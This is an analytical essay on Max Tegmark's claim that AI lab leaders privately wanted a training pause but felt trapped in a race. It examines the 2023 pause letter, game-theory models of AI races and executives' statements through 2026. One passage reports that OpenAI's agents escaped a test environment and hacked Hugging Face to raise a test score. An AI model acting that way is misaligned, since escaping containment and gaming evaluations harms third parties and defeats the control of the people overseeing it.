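# Max Tegmark's claim that AI executives privately wanted a pause but could not stop alone

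## The 2023 pause letter and what Tegmark said about the executives

Max Tegmark is a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce the risk of catastrophe from powerful technologies. He founded it with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Fortune (2023) counted the institute among the most vocal groups calling for AI regulation. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest systems for at least six months, but no pause followed. That September, Tegmark told the Guardian that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were trapped in a race with each other.

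Tegmark claimed both that the executives wanted a pause and that none of them could stop alone. Either claim could be true without the other, since an executive could want to stop and have the power to, or lack that power and be happy to carry on.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, was then the state of the art. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outsiders would audit them. Work on making existing systems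 safer and more accurate could continue.

Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It explained that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors", meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI systems and are now called frontier labs. Critics had complained that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute replied that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to every run above some threshold.

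A pause is a halt in training systems more powerful than existing ones, for a set time or until some condition is met. In a slowdown, also called "pacing", a company keeps developing but less quickly than it could. Supporters of one do not always support the other. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back tools for pacing development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the companies to have the option of slowing down later.

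The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several organisations concerned with AI. It has gathered 31,810 signatures. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed early, and by the end of March 2023 the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives among the signatories. If as few companies could train anything beyond GPT-4 as the institute believed, very few of these executives can have run one, so the count is weak evidence of what the heads of those companies wanted. The early list also included false names, which the institute blamed on a leak before publication.

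Development sped up instead. Six months later, Gizmodo (2023) judged that the supposed pause had been "more like a firing gun". Mollman (2023) reported that Musk, who started a rival lab that year, had not thought anyone would agree to the pause. Tegmark told Semafor, in Albergotti's *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023), that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" and had mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Since the letter's own organiser had not expected a pause, whatever the labs' leaders wanted, the labs' failure to stop is weak evidence about what those leaders wanted.

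The letter's signatories wanted a joint halt, not a unilateral pause, in which one company stops while its rivals carry on. This matters for what Tegmark said later, because an executive who wanted a pause and feared only the competition could have publicly offered a conditional pause in the spring of 2023, saying that their company would stop if the others did. The offer would not have required the company to give up any ground until its rivals did. There may have been good reasons to keep quiet, such as possible objections from investors, but they are different from the reasons not to stop alone.

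### The remark in the Guardian

In an interview the Guardian published on 21 September 2023, Tegmark said, "I felt that privately a lot of corporate leaders I talked to wanted" a pause, "but they were trapped in this race to the bottom against each other." He concluded that "no company can pause alone."

A race to the bottom is competition in which each firm cuts safety or caution because its rivals do. The argument depends largely on this idea, because such a race can end badly even if nobody involved is a bad person and everyone regrets the result.

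Tegmark's wording is softer than the headline version. "I felt" reports an impression. He did not claim that any executive had told him outright, "I want a pause and I cannot have one", though perhaps some did. He named nobody and gave no number. "Corporate leaders" is also a wider group than the heads of frontier labs, who were the only ones with any training to pause. The next clause, about a race "against each other", suggests that he meant competing AI developers, but it doesn't establish how many of the handful of frontier lab heads he was including.

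In the Semafor interview, Max Tegmark mentioned talking to leaders at AI companies about how soon they expected AI to match human abilities. But an executive talking to the country's best-known advocate of a pause has some reason to sound sympathetic, and blaming competitors is easy. Tegmark also had a reason to believe that executives wanted a pause, because a moratorium is easier to sell to politicians if the industry secretly wants one. His impression may still be right, but the remark alone is weak evidence for it.

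The idea was also older than the interview. In the FAQ of 31 March 2023, published within days of the letter, the Future of Life Institute wrote of the lab leaders that "We also believe they themselves would like a pause". The staff added that the leaders "might feel competitive pressure" to continue, and that a public commitment by all the labs would relieve it. Tegmark may have been drawing on earlier conversations, since he had known people in the field for years. But when he said in September that he had felt this in talking to executives, his organisation had already held the position for almost six months, and people tend to hear confirmation of views they already hold. His description of the leaders as "trapped" was also less careful than the FAQ's statement that they "might" feel pressure.

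The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* (2023) quotes Tegmark's remedy from the same Guardian interview: more powerful models must wait until they can meet agreed safety standards, and "Agreeing on what the safety standards are will naturally cause the pause." This September proposal reversed the order set out in March, when the labs were to stop first and write the standards during the pause.

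If the executives really were trapped, the new order has the advantage that no one has to volunteer to stop. A company and its rivals all wait until they can show that their next models are safe. In Semafor, Tegmark compared this to drug approval, where a firm must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, before it can sell a drug.

But standards would "naturally" cause a pause only if existing methods couldn't meet them. If companies set the standards themselves, the competitive pressure that keeps them from pausing should also lead them to choose standards they can meet on schedule. Governments could write stricter rules instead, as Tegmark wanted, but then legal force would cause the pause, and the agreement would be a step toward it.

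### Ambition, profit and the race in Tegmark's other accounts

Tegmark described the executives differently in his Semafor interview, which appeared on 22 September, one day after the Guardian's. He told Albergotti that everybody was driving at full speed towards a cliff "because there's a lot of money right off the edge", and that thick fog kept them from knowing exactly where the edge was. Many of the drivers, he said, believed that when they reached it they would "get so much power from the technology" that they could turn round and stop all the others behind them.

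That ambition is hard to reconcile with reluctance. Executives who felt trapped in a race would be glad if anyone stopped it, but on this account they expect to win and want to be the ones who stop it.

Tegmark could have had different people in mind on the two days, since "a lot of corporate leaders" and "many of them" leave room for both kinds. One person could also fit both descriptions. Suppose an executive thinks the technology is dangerous and would welcome a general halt, but doubts one will ever come, and concludes that the least bad outcome is to get there first and then hold everyone else back. This executive does want the race to end, but by winning it and then imposing a stop on the others. The signatories of March 2023 wanted a halt for all, with outside experts auditing the results. An executive who simply wants out should accept a joint pause at any time, while one who hopes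 to win and then stop the rest has a reason to refuse a pause when ahead and support one when behind.

A month later Tegmark gave a third account, in writing, after Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, invited him to a forum on AI. The *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), dated 24 October, attributes the race to "a tech sector market dynamic" in which the prospect of investment and "perverse profit incentives" drive companies to build the most powerful systems possible at the expense of safety. Tegmark wrote that leading companies openly aim at superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every task. He reminded the senators that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all signed a statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but he did not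 mention any executives privately wanting a pause.

Its absence is a little surprising. He was asking senators for independent audits, licences that put the burden of proof on the developer, and liability when systems cause harm, and saying that the executives wanted this too would have helped his case. Perhaps he didn't want to expose private conversations, or perhaps he thought the executives' public admissions of danger made the point well enough.

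The statement also changes what the trap consists of. In the Guardian account, each company races because the others do, and could stop if they all stopped. But a company with no rivals might still build the most powerful system it could for profit, if investors would pay for it. Competition strengthens that temptation, but an executive driven by profit alone is tempted rather than trapped, and would still be tempted without rivals. Tegmark did not separate competition from profit, and most people don't in conversation.

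Tegmark has continued to describe AI companies as caught in a race, but he has mostly stopped describing their executives as reluctant. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute declared that the companies "remain locked in an accelerating race". The same statement warned politicians about "Big Tech recklessness", an odd charge if the companies are trapped. In December 2025 Tegmark told the Los Angeles Times, in an article available on Magzter, that the lack of regulation "puts them in a race to the bottom against each other" in which "they just don't have the incentives to prioritize safety". This is close to his Guardian remark, but it doesn't imply that the executives ever wanted to be careful.

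The claim that competition prevents restraint stayed the same from 2023 to the end of 2025. The claim that the executives secretly wanted restraint is clearest in 2023, in the FAQ and the Guardian, but Tegmark has also described them in ways that suggest the opposite.

### What could test the claim

Private wishes leave little evidence, but executives talk to colleagues, some of whom later talk to the public, and they write messages that can surface in court. They also make public statements, which count for more when the speaker has something to lose by making them. The best evidence would be a specific offer, from a company that was ahead at the time, to stop if named rivals did. There are far more public statements to draw on now than in 2023. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development on a single Saturday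 in September 2026, although *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Associated Press, 2026) soon described a sector at odds over the idea. Those endorsements concern a slowdown rather than a pause, and they came three years and several generations of models after the conversations Tegmark was recalling. The executives may have become cautious only since then.

The claim that a company cannot pause alone might mean that it would go bankrupt, that it would lose its staff and its lead, or that it would survive but achieve nothing because others would build the same system a few months later. The theory of races helps to distinguish these meanings. Cases in which a lab held something back help too, since a lab that did so and prospered would count against the claim that no company can pause alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that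 reviewers for the institute's safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. This is harder to interpret, because a company might do so either because competition left it no choice or because it had never much wanted to stop. The reasons each company gave, and what its rivals were doing at the time, might help to tell which.

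The remedy has a clearer test. Companies have been writing safety standards since 2023, so one can check whether any lab has stopped or delayed a training run because the planned system fell short of a standard its competitors had also accepted.

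## Whether racing companies are trapped, and what a "suicide race" changes

Months before his remark in the Guardian (2023), Tegmark offered a theory of why people who feared a technology would keep building it. In the spring of 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Max Tegmark*, he blamed Moloch, using the name for competition that drives everyone toward an outcome none of them wants. In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom parents sacrificed their children. The usage comes from *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, which the podcast lists among the works mentioned in the episode.

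One of Tegmark's examples was overfishing. Each crew earns more by catching more, and a crew that holds back only leaves fish for the others, so together they deplete the stock. He thought the heads of the big AI companies were idealists in the same position. He said shareholders could replace any of them who slowed down, but public pressure on the whole industry would help them justify stopping together.

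In a clip from the conversation, *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, he said that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis "want to slow down once they feel it gets scary" but were stuck. This is more specific than the Guardian remark, which named nobody, but it describes a weaker wish, because someone who wants to slow down later may not want a pause now.

The phrase "suicide race" dates from the same spring. In his TIME essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) called the race to superintelligence "probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it'", meaning the machine. He also wrote "No player can pause alone", an early version of the Guardian line.

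Tegmark defined "suicide race" in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a post opposing a US attempt to beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any cognitive task at least as well as a person. He wrote that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, whereas in a suicide race both sides "lose massively" as soon as either reaches the finish line. A month later, in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he used the phrase to criticise a congressional commission's proposal for a crash programme to build AGI.

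The definition depends on his forecast that somebody will build AGI before anybody knows how to control it. If AGI can be controlled, the race can have a winner. One reader who agreed with much of the post replied that decent plans for controlling such systems exist, so "it's not clearly a suicide race".

Moloch and the suicide race are harder to reconcile than Tegmark's use of them suggests. A fishing crew earns more by fishing more. But if winning the race ruins the winner too, it is less obvious why an executive who believed this would keep racing just because others were.

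### When fear of a rival is a reason to race

Suppose two labs each choose whether to pause or race. The numbers that follow are invented and serve only as an illustration. If both pause, each gets 6. A lab that races alone gets 10, and the one that paused gets 0. If both race, each gets 5. Racing also risks a catastrophe that costs each lab 100, whoever causes it. The chance of catastrophe is p1 if one lab races and p2 if both do. Subtracting the expected cost from each payoff gives this:

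| p1 and p2 | Both pause | Lone racer | Lone pauser | Both race | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 6 | 8 | −2 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% and 8% | 6 | 5 | −5 | −3 | Stag hunt |
| 10% and 20% | 6 | 0 | −10 | −15 | Pausing is always better |
| 20% and 20% | 6 | −10 | −20 | −15 | Stag hunt |

At 2% and 4%, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, as in the overfishing case, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. If its rival pauses, a lab gets 8 by racing and 6 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and loses 2 by pausing. So both race and get 1 each, though each would get 6 if both paused. A promise to pause would do little, because each lab would gain by breaking it, so somebody has to enforce the pause.

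At 5% and 8%, the labs are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the other does and races only for fear that the other will. A lab whose rival pauses now gets 6 by pausing and 5 by racing. If its rival races, it still races too, because it loses 3 by racing and 5 by pausing. An executive in this position could honestly say that they wanted a pause but couldn't stop alone. They would also have a strong reason to say so publicly, since a rival with the same preferences would stop too if it believed them.

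At 10% and 20%, a lab is not trapped, because even against a racing rival it loses 10 by pausing and 15 by racing. An executive who believed these numbers would stop alone, and one who believed them but kept racing could not blame the competition.

But a more dangerous race does not always weaken a lab's excuse for joining it. At 20% and 20%, the game is a stag hunt again. If the rival races, the chance of catastrophe is 20% whether or not the lab races too, so the lab does better to race and collect the payoff of 5.

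If its rival is racing, a lab's choice depends on how much danger it would add by racing too. With these payoffs, it should race if it would add less than 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If its rival has stopped, the choice depends on p1, the chance of catastrophe when one lab races alone, and the lab prefers not to race once p1 exceeds 4%. If the loss from catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the thresholds would fall to half a percentage point and 0.4%.

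Taken literally, a suicide race is an extreme stag hunt. If everyone is certain to die once any lab carries on, a lab whose rival races loses 95 by racing too and 100 by pausing. Its choice affects only the 5 it earns before everyone dies. Both labs would still do far better by pausing together.

An executive who believes the race is suicidal can still be trapped, but only if they also believe that their own restraint would barely lower the danger, or that they would win more safely than a rival would. The first belief is easier to hold with ten labs than with two, and harder for the lab in front if the others copy what it does. To illustrate the second, suppose the danger is 20% if the rival races alone but 15% if both race, because the more careful lab might win. Racing then means a loss of 10, and pausing a loss of 20. This second belief is convenient, and at most one of two rivals can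 be right about it.

The illustration also treats each lab as one person, which is too simple given Tegmark's point about shareholders. A chief executive who believes the 10% and 20% figures wants to pause whatever the rival does, while shareholders who believe the 2% and 4% figures want to race whatever the rival does. If the shareholders can dismiss the executive, then they, rather than the rival, prevent the executive from pausing. The executive would still be stuck if the rival stopped, because the shareholders would still want to race. A rule that bound every lab would free the executive to pause.

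In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview the Council on Foreign Relations published in September 2026, Martin mentioned both pressures. He said OpenAI and Anthropic see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma" in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But he described a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma each lab would race even if it knew its rival had stopped, so assurance wouldn't help. Martin added that both companies were preparing to go public, and that the likely market reaction gave them a strong incentive not to slow down.

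### What formal models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race in which teams cannot pause. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", e. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

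If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each of n teams settles on a safety level of μ/(en), or on complete safety if that fraction is 1 or more. The variable e is the enmity between teams, and μ is the highest capability a team can have, so a large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With two teams, μ at 1 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the safety level and the chance of disaster are both 50%. With five such teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity is only 0.5, with μ still at 1, the chance is zero.

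Racing does push these teams towards recklessness, as Tegmark says, but how far depends on how much they mind losing. Executives who cared mainly that AI arrived safely, and little about who built it, would have low enmity, and a race between few enough of them might do little harm. If the two hostile teams know their own capabilities, or everybody's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. This weakens the hope that labs will reassure each other by revealing how far they have got.

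Later work allows the competitors to stop, though it mostly concerns countries. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the beliefs of people who advocate a race. These are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these beliefs make racing a terrible idea. A rival facing permanent subordination might attack to prevent it. A system that could defeat a great power's army would be an existential threat to its own makers if they lost control of it, and if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly concludes that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to lead to war.

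Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", which is another name for the stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table swaps these last two payoffs, which would make restraint best in every case, but their text makes the intended order clear.) States can escape the dilemma by credibly promising to hold back if the other side does. Even a public statement helps a little, because breaking it damages credibility. The heads of the labs could have made this kind of promise in 2023 by offering to pause if the others did.

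They also give an example in which a state races anyway. The US believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as disastrous as losing control itself, even if China keeps control. Racing is therefore the safer choice, but this would reverse if an agreement cut China's chance below 10%, or if the US put its own chance of losing control at 30%.

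Not all of this applies to companies. The danger of losing control applies in full. The risk of war matters less to a company deciding whether to race, since OpenAI, for example, presumably doesn't expect Anthropic to bomb its data centres. But losing the race is also less terrible for a company, because the firm that comes second may still make a lot of money.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a state would pause even if its rival did not. Two of the seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, so a result that favors a moratorium isn't surprising, but anyone can check the algebra. In the model, each of two states either races or pauses. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins. Whether a state would pause then depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner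 gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe win.

Their formulas give thresholds for two equally capable states when the winner takes everything and uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels plotted. Both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each prefers to pause even if the other races. Most people would surely rate human extinction as more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so hardly anyone who took the danger seriously would seem to be trapped.

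But "pause" here means something closer to a very careful slowdown than to a halt. A state that pauses can still win, and does so about 18% of the time against an equally capable rival that races. If both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but does so safely. If the pausing state really stopped and could not win, its rival would certainly win, and the chance of catastrophe would be 15% whether that state raced or not. Racing would then be the better response however bad the catastrophe, as it is at 20% and 20% in the illustration. So the paper makes a better case for slowing down alone than for stopping alone.

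Its findings on unequal states bear more directly on the claim that "no company can pause alone". A state with a large lead can be careful because it will probably win anyway. With the same settings, if its lead is twice the speed it would give up for full safety, it prefers to pause however mild the catastrophe. The state behind may still race in the hope of overtaking, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". If companies behave similarly, the claim to be trapped is weakest for a lab with a clear lead and strongest for labs that are nearly level. The model has only two players, though, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would make pausing harder to sustain.

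### The race with China

An agreement among all the American labs would still leave out China's. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause for this reason. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters".

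Bessent may be right that China would carry on, but it doesn't follow that the US has to. That depends on how much danger America adds by racing and on whether falling behind is as bad as losing control. To say "nothing else matters" is to assume that falling behind is the worst possible outcome. Someone who thinks a race could kill everybody would disagree. If that outcome is very unlikely, as others believe, then "suicide race" is the wrong description.

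Tegmark thinks the premise is wrong too. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* (summer 2026), he said that the Chinese government "really likes to be in control" and would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. He pointed out that China had just cracked down on AI girlfriends and requires labels on AI-generated content. He added that Leonid Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter made nuclear agreements, though they trusted each other very little, because neither wanted a nuclear war.

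He is probably right that Beijing wants control. The rules he cites show that it will restrict its own companies, but they cover chatbot companions and labels, not superintelligence. A government that wants control will stop for that reason only if it expects to lose control. If Chinese officials believe their engineers can control a powerful system, the same desire is a reason to build one. A reader of *The Hopium Wars* also objected that either country could impose strict standards on consumer products while secretly pursuing AGI for its military.

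In replies to readers, Tegmark went further than the Brezhnev comparison. He argued that China and the US would each hold back out of self-interest, even without an agreement, once their leaders understood the payoffs. This is the 10% and 20% case in the illustration, where pausing is better whatever the rival does.

That is hard to reconcile with what he says about companies. If a suicide race gives each government enough reason to stop alone, it should give each company enough reason too. He could answer that a government can remove far more of the danger than one company can, because it can halt every lab in its country at once, or that shareholders can't dismiss a government for being careful. Both points are fair, but Chinese labs could carry on after an American halt just as Google could after a halt at OpenAI, so the difference is one of degree.

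The size of the American lead also matters. President Trump, in a clip that Democracy Now! played before the interview, said that the US was "leading China in AI by a lot" but that he didn't want restrictions to leave it in second place. If the lead is as big as he says, the US has room to slow down, since a country that is a year ahead can give up several months and still be in front. It could not pause indefinitely and stay ahead unless China slowed down too.

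*The Hopium Wars* quotes Dario Amodei as wanting a coalition of democracies to gain "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI, partly by "scaling quickly". Martin recounts that by September 2026, Amodei was calling for the best models to improve more slowly. These positions are compatible if the purpose of getting ahead is to gain time for safety work. Tegmark objects that trying to get ahead virtually guarantees that China will race too, and that both sides will then cut corners. The time gained would also be lost if American companies spent it racing each other.

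China's speed also depends partly on America's. Katzke and Futerman warn that spies could steal an American project's research and trained models, which would let a rival keep pace with less work of its own. To the extent this happens, American progress speeds up Chinese progress, and an American slowdown would slow both. Bessent's argument is strongest if China can advance as quickly on its own. Even then, it doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have to race each other, since Washington could slow both at once. Their executives have a better excuse than Bessent, because they can't order their competitors to slow down and his government could.

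## What lab leaders and their confidants have said

### Replies to the 2023 letter

Within days of the 2023 letter, the hosts of the Hard Fork podcast asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to stop. "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" he replied, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*. Pichai liked the spirit of the letter and wanted regulation, and he saw no way to pause effectively without governments. His remarks publicly supported the part of Tegmark's claim that a company can't usefully stop alone, but he didn't say that he wanted a pause, or that Google would join one if the others did.

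OpenAI had come closer to a conditional offer in February 2023, before the letter. According to Mollman, the company wrote that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit how fast the computing power used for new models grows. Such an agreement would mean a joint slowdown rather than a pause. The letter's signatories replied that the time had come.

Sam Altman disagreed, telling an audience at MIT on 13 April 2023 that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Business Insider reported that he also agreed with "parts of the thrust" and pointed out that OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for more than six months after training it.

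A month later Senator Josh Hawley asked Altman whether he would pause development for six months or longer. Altman replied that "the frame of the letter is wrong", according to the transcript in *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He wanted audits, red teaming (in which experts attack a system to find its faults) and safety standards that a model must meet before training, "not a calendar-clock pause". He expected times when "we really do need to take a pause", but said OpenAI had not yet found anything that would stop it from training its next model.

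He also told Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. If so, a six-month pause would have disrupted OpenAI's plans very little, and fear of rivals doesn't explain well why he refused to back one. He may have worried that six months would become twelve, since he asked, "Do we pause for another six?", but that is an objection to any pause, with or without rivals.

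Altman's answer fits what Tegmark said that spring on the Lex Fridman podcast, that Altman and Hassabis wanted to slow down once things got scary. Altman held that view openly, and he wanted to stop later, if warning signs appeared. His answer fits the Guardian remark less well. Tegmark may not have seen much difference, because Altman was asking for safety standards, and by September Tegmark believed that agreed standards would bring about a pause. He could have sincerely taken an executive's honest statement that the industry needed standards as support for a pause.

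Gary Marcus, a professor who had signed the letter, told the same hearing that he took it "spiritually, not literally". He wanted a moratorium on releasing systems to the public until there were good safety cases, and wasn't sure that OpenAI needed to pause GPT-5. If even a signatory could read the letter that loosely, an executive could tell Tegmark that he sympathised with it without intending to halt a training run.

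Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who then worked for Meta, thought the executives had a different motive. On 29 October 2023, in a post that DailyAI reproduced, Tegmark told LeCun that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the warnings of Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and several scientists. LeCun replied that those three executives were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment", as Futurism reported, and that the greater threat was powerful companies seizing control of AI's future. He also accused Tegmark of risking "catastrophe" by obstructing progress, according to TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*.

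LeCun was talking about his employer's competitors, and his accusation concerns what they did rather than what they wanted. It still complicates Tegmark's claim, because a company in the lead can gain from rules that stop everyone from advancing, so an executive might sincerely want a pause for reasons unrelated to danger.

### Reports of private conversations

In April 2023 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein reported similar private conversations. He wrote that people working on AI kept telling him they wanted governments to regulate them, even if that slowed them down, because competition was making them go too fast. His column is better evidence of such feelings in the industry than Tegmark's remark, because Klein wrote it five months before the Guardian interview and had no petition to promote. But he didn't name these people, they may not have been executives, and they wanted regulation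 rather than a pause.

David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, later made a stronger claim about the executives in evidence to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca. He said they are "desperate" because they are a few years away from building something that scares them. He said they want something to "step in and defuse the race" but generally don't believe that anything can.

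This is very close to Tegmark's account, but Krueger presented it as what he thought was going on and cited no conversation. Like Tegmark, he had a policy to promote, in his case limits on access to AI chips. Besides the belief that somebody else will build it if they don't, he mentioned the desire "to make tons of money" and, for some people in the industry, a wish to see AI replace humanity as the next step in evolution, which would give them no reason to want a pause.

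### From Davos to "Pacing the Frontier"

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace" than he was predicting, and Dario Amodei agreed, saying "I would prefer that." On another panel, when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Hassabis answered, "I think so." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reported both exchanges.

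Hassabis's answer is closer to what Tegmark described than anything Pichai or Altman said in 2023, because he agreed to a pause if every company in every country joined. But nobody expects that to happen, so he risked nothing by agreeing. If he had offered to stop as soon as OpenAI and Anthropic did, they might have held him to it.

Both men also said they could not act alone. Hassabis said a pause would need international collaboration, and Amodei said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Transformer called their position a prisoner's dilemma, though Hassabis's answer fits a stag hunt better. Amodei's concern with enforcement suggests he expected somebody to cheat.

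In June, Anthropic openly asked for a way to coordinate a "pause" across the world, which no other frontier lab had done, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a better score on a test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He told the Invest Like the Best podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare. He was describing a possible slowdown rather than a pause, but his position had changed since 2023, when he saw no reason not to train the next model.

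A week after that disclosure, employees of AI companies released "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Wildeford's remark that the signatories he knew "don't want a pause" is consistent with this, and so is Anthropic's request in June, since a company can want the ability to slow down without wanting to use it yet.

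Senior signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with the White House the need for pacing. The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement.

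Even with that much official approval, 267 of the 1,134 people who had signed by the end of the first day, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to the copy that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. This gives some support to Tegmark's assumption that people in the industry want more caution than they admit to in public, although the evidence is about staff rather than chief executives.

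### The September endorsements

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, though he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He committed Anthropic to taking one step alone, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees so that they could check its safety practices. The slowdown itself depended on coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then on an attempt to include authoritarian governments.

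He also warned that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Tegmark had not mentioned this legal obstacle in the Guardian. Companies would face it even if they trusted each other completely.

According to Berkowitz, Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, Altman agreed early in the afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said in the evening that the direction was right but the details needed working through. Altman soon clarified that he did not mean stopping. The Associated Press reported that he wrote that progress would still be rapid, but "slower than it otherwise could be". Days earlier, his colleague Chris Lehane had gone a little further, promising that OpenAI would support international ways of deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". None of the four executives offered to pause, and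 only Musk had signed the 2023 letter.

In September 2026, the executives had reasons to sound cautious that had little to do with what they wanted. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Berkowitz (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. Berkowitz also pointed out that Anthropic was a major customer for Musk's data centres.

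Amodei's critics focused on his company's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. If every lab slowed equally, Anthropic would stay in front. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic.

That may be part of it. But OpenAI was behind, by Karpf's account, and Altman agreed with Amodei within hours. His support could also be selfish, because a slowdown stops the leader from pulling further away. If executives have a selfish reason to support a slowdown whatever their position in the race, that reason is weak evidence that any one of them is insincere.

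David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. Slowing down alone would be strong evidence that they were sincere. Failing to do so would prove less than Sacks thought, because the executives argued that they needed the others to slow down too, and continuing to race while their rivals race is consistent with that argument.

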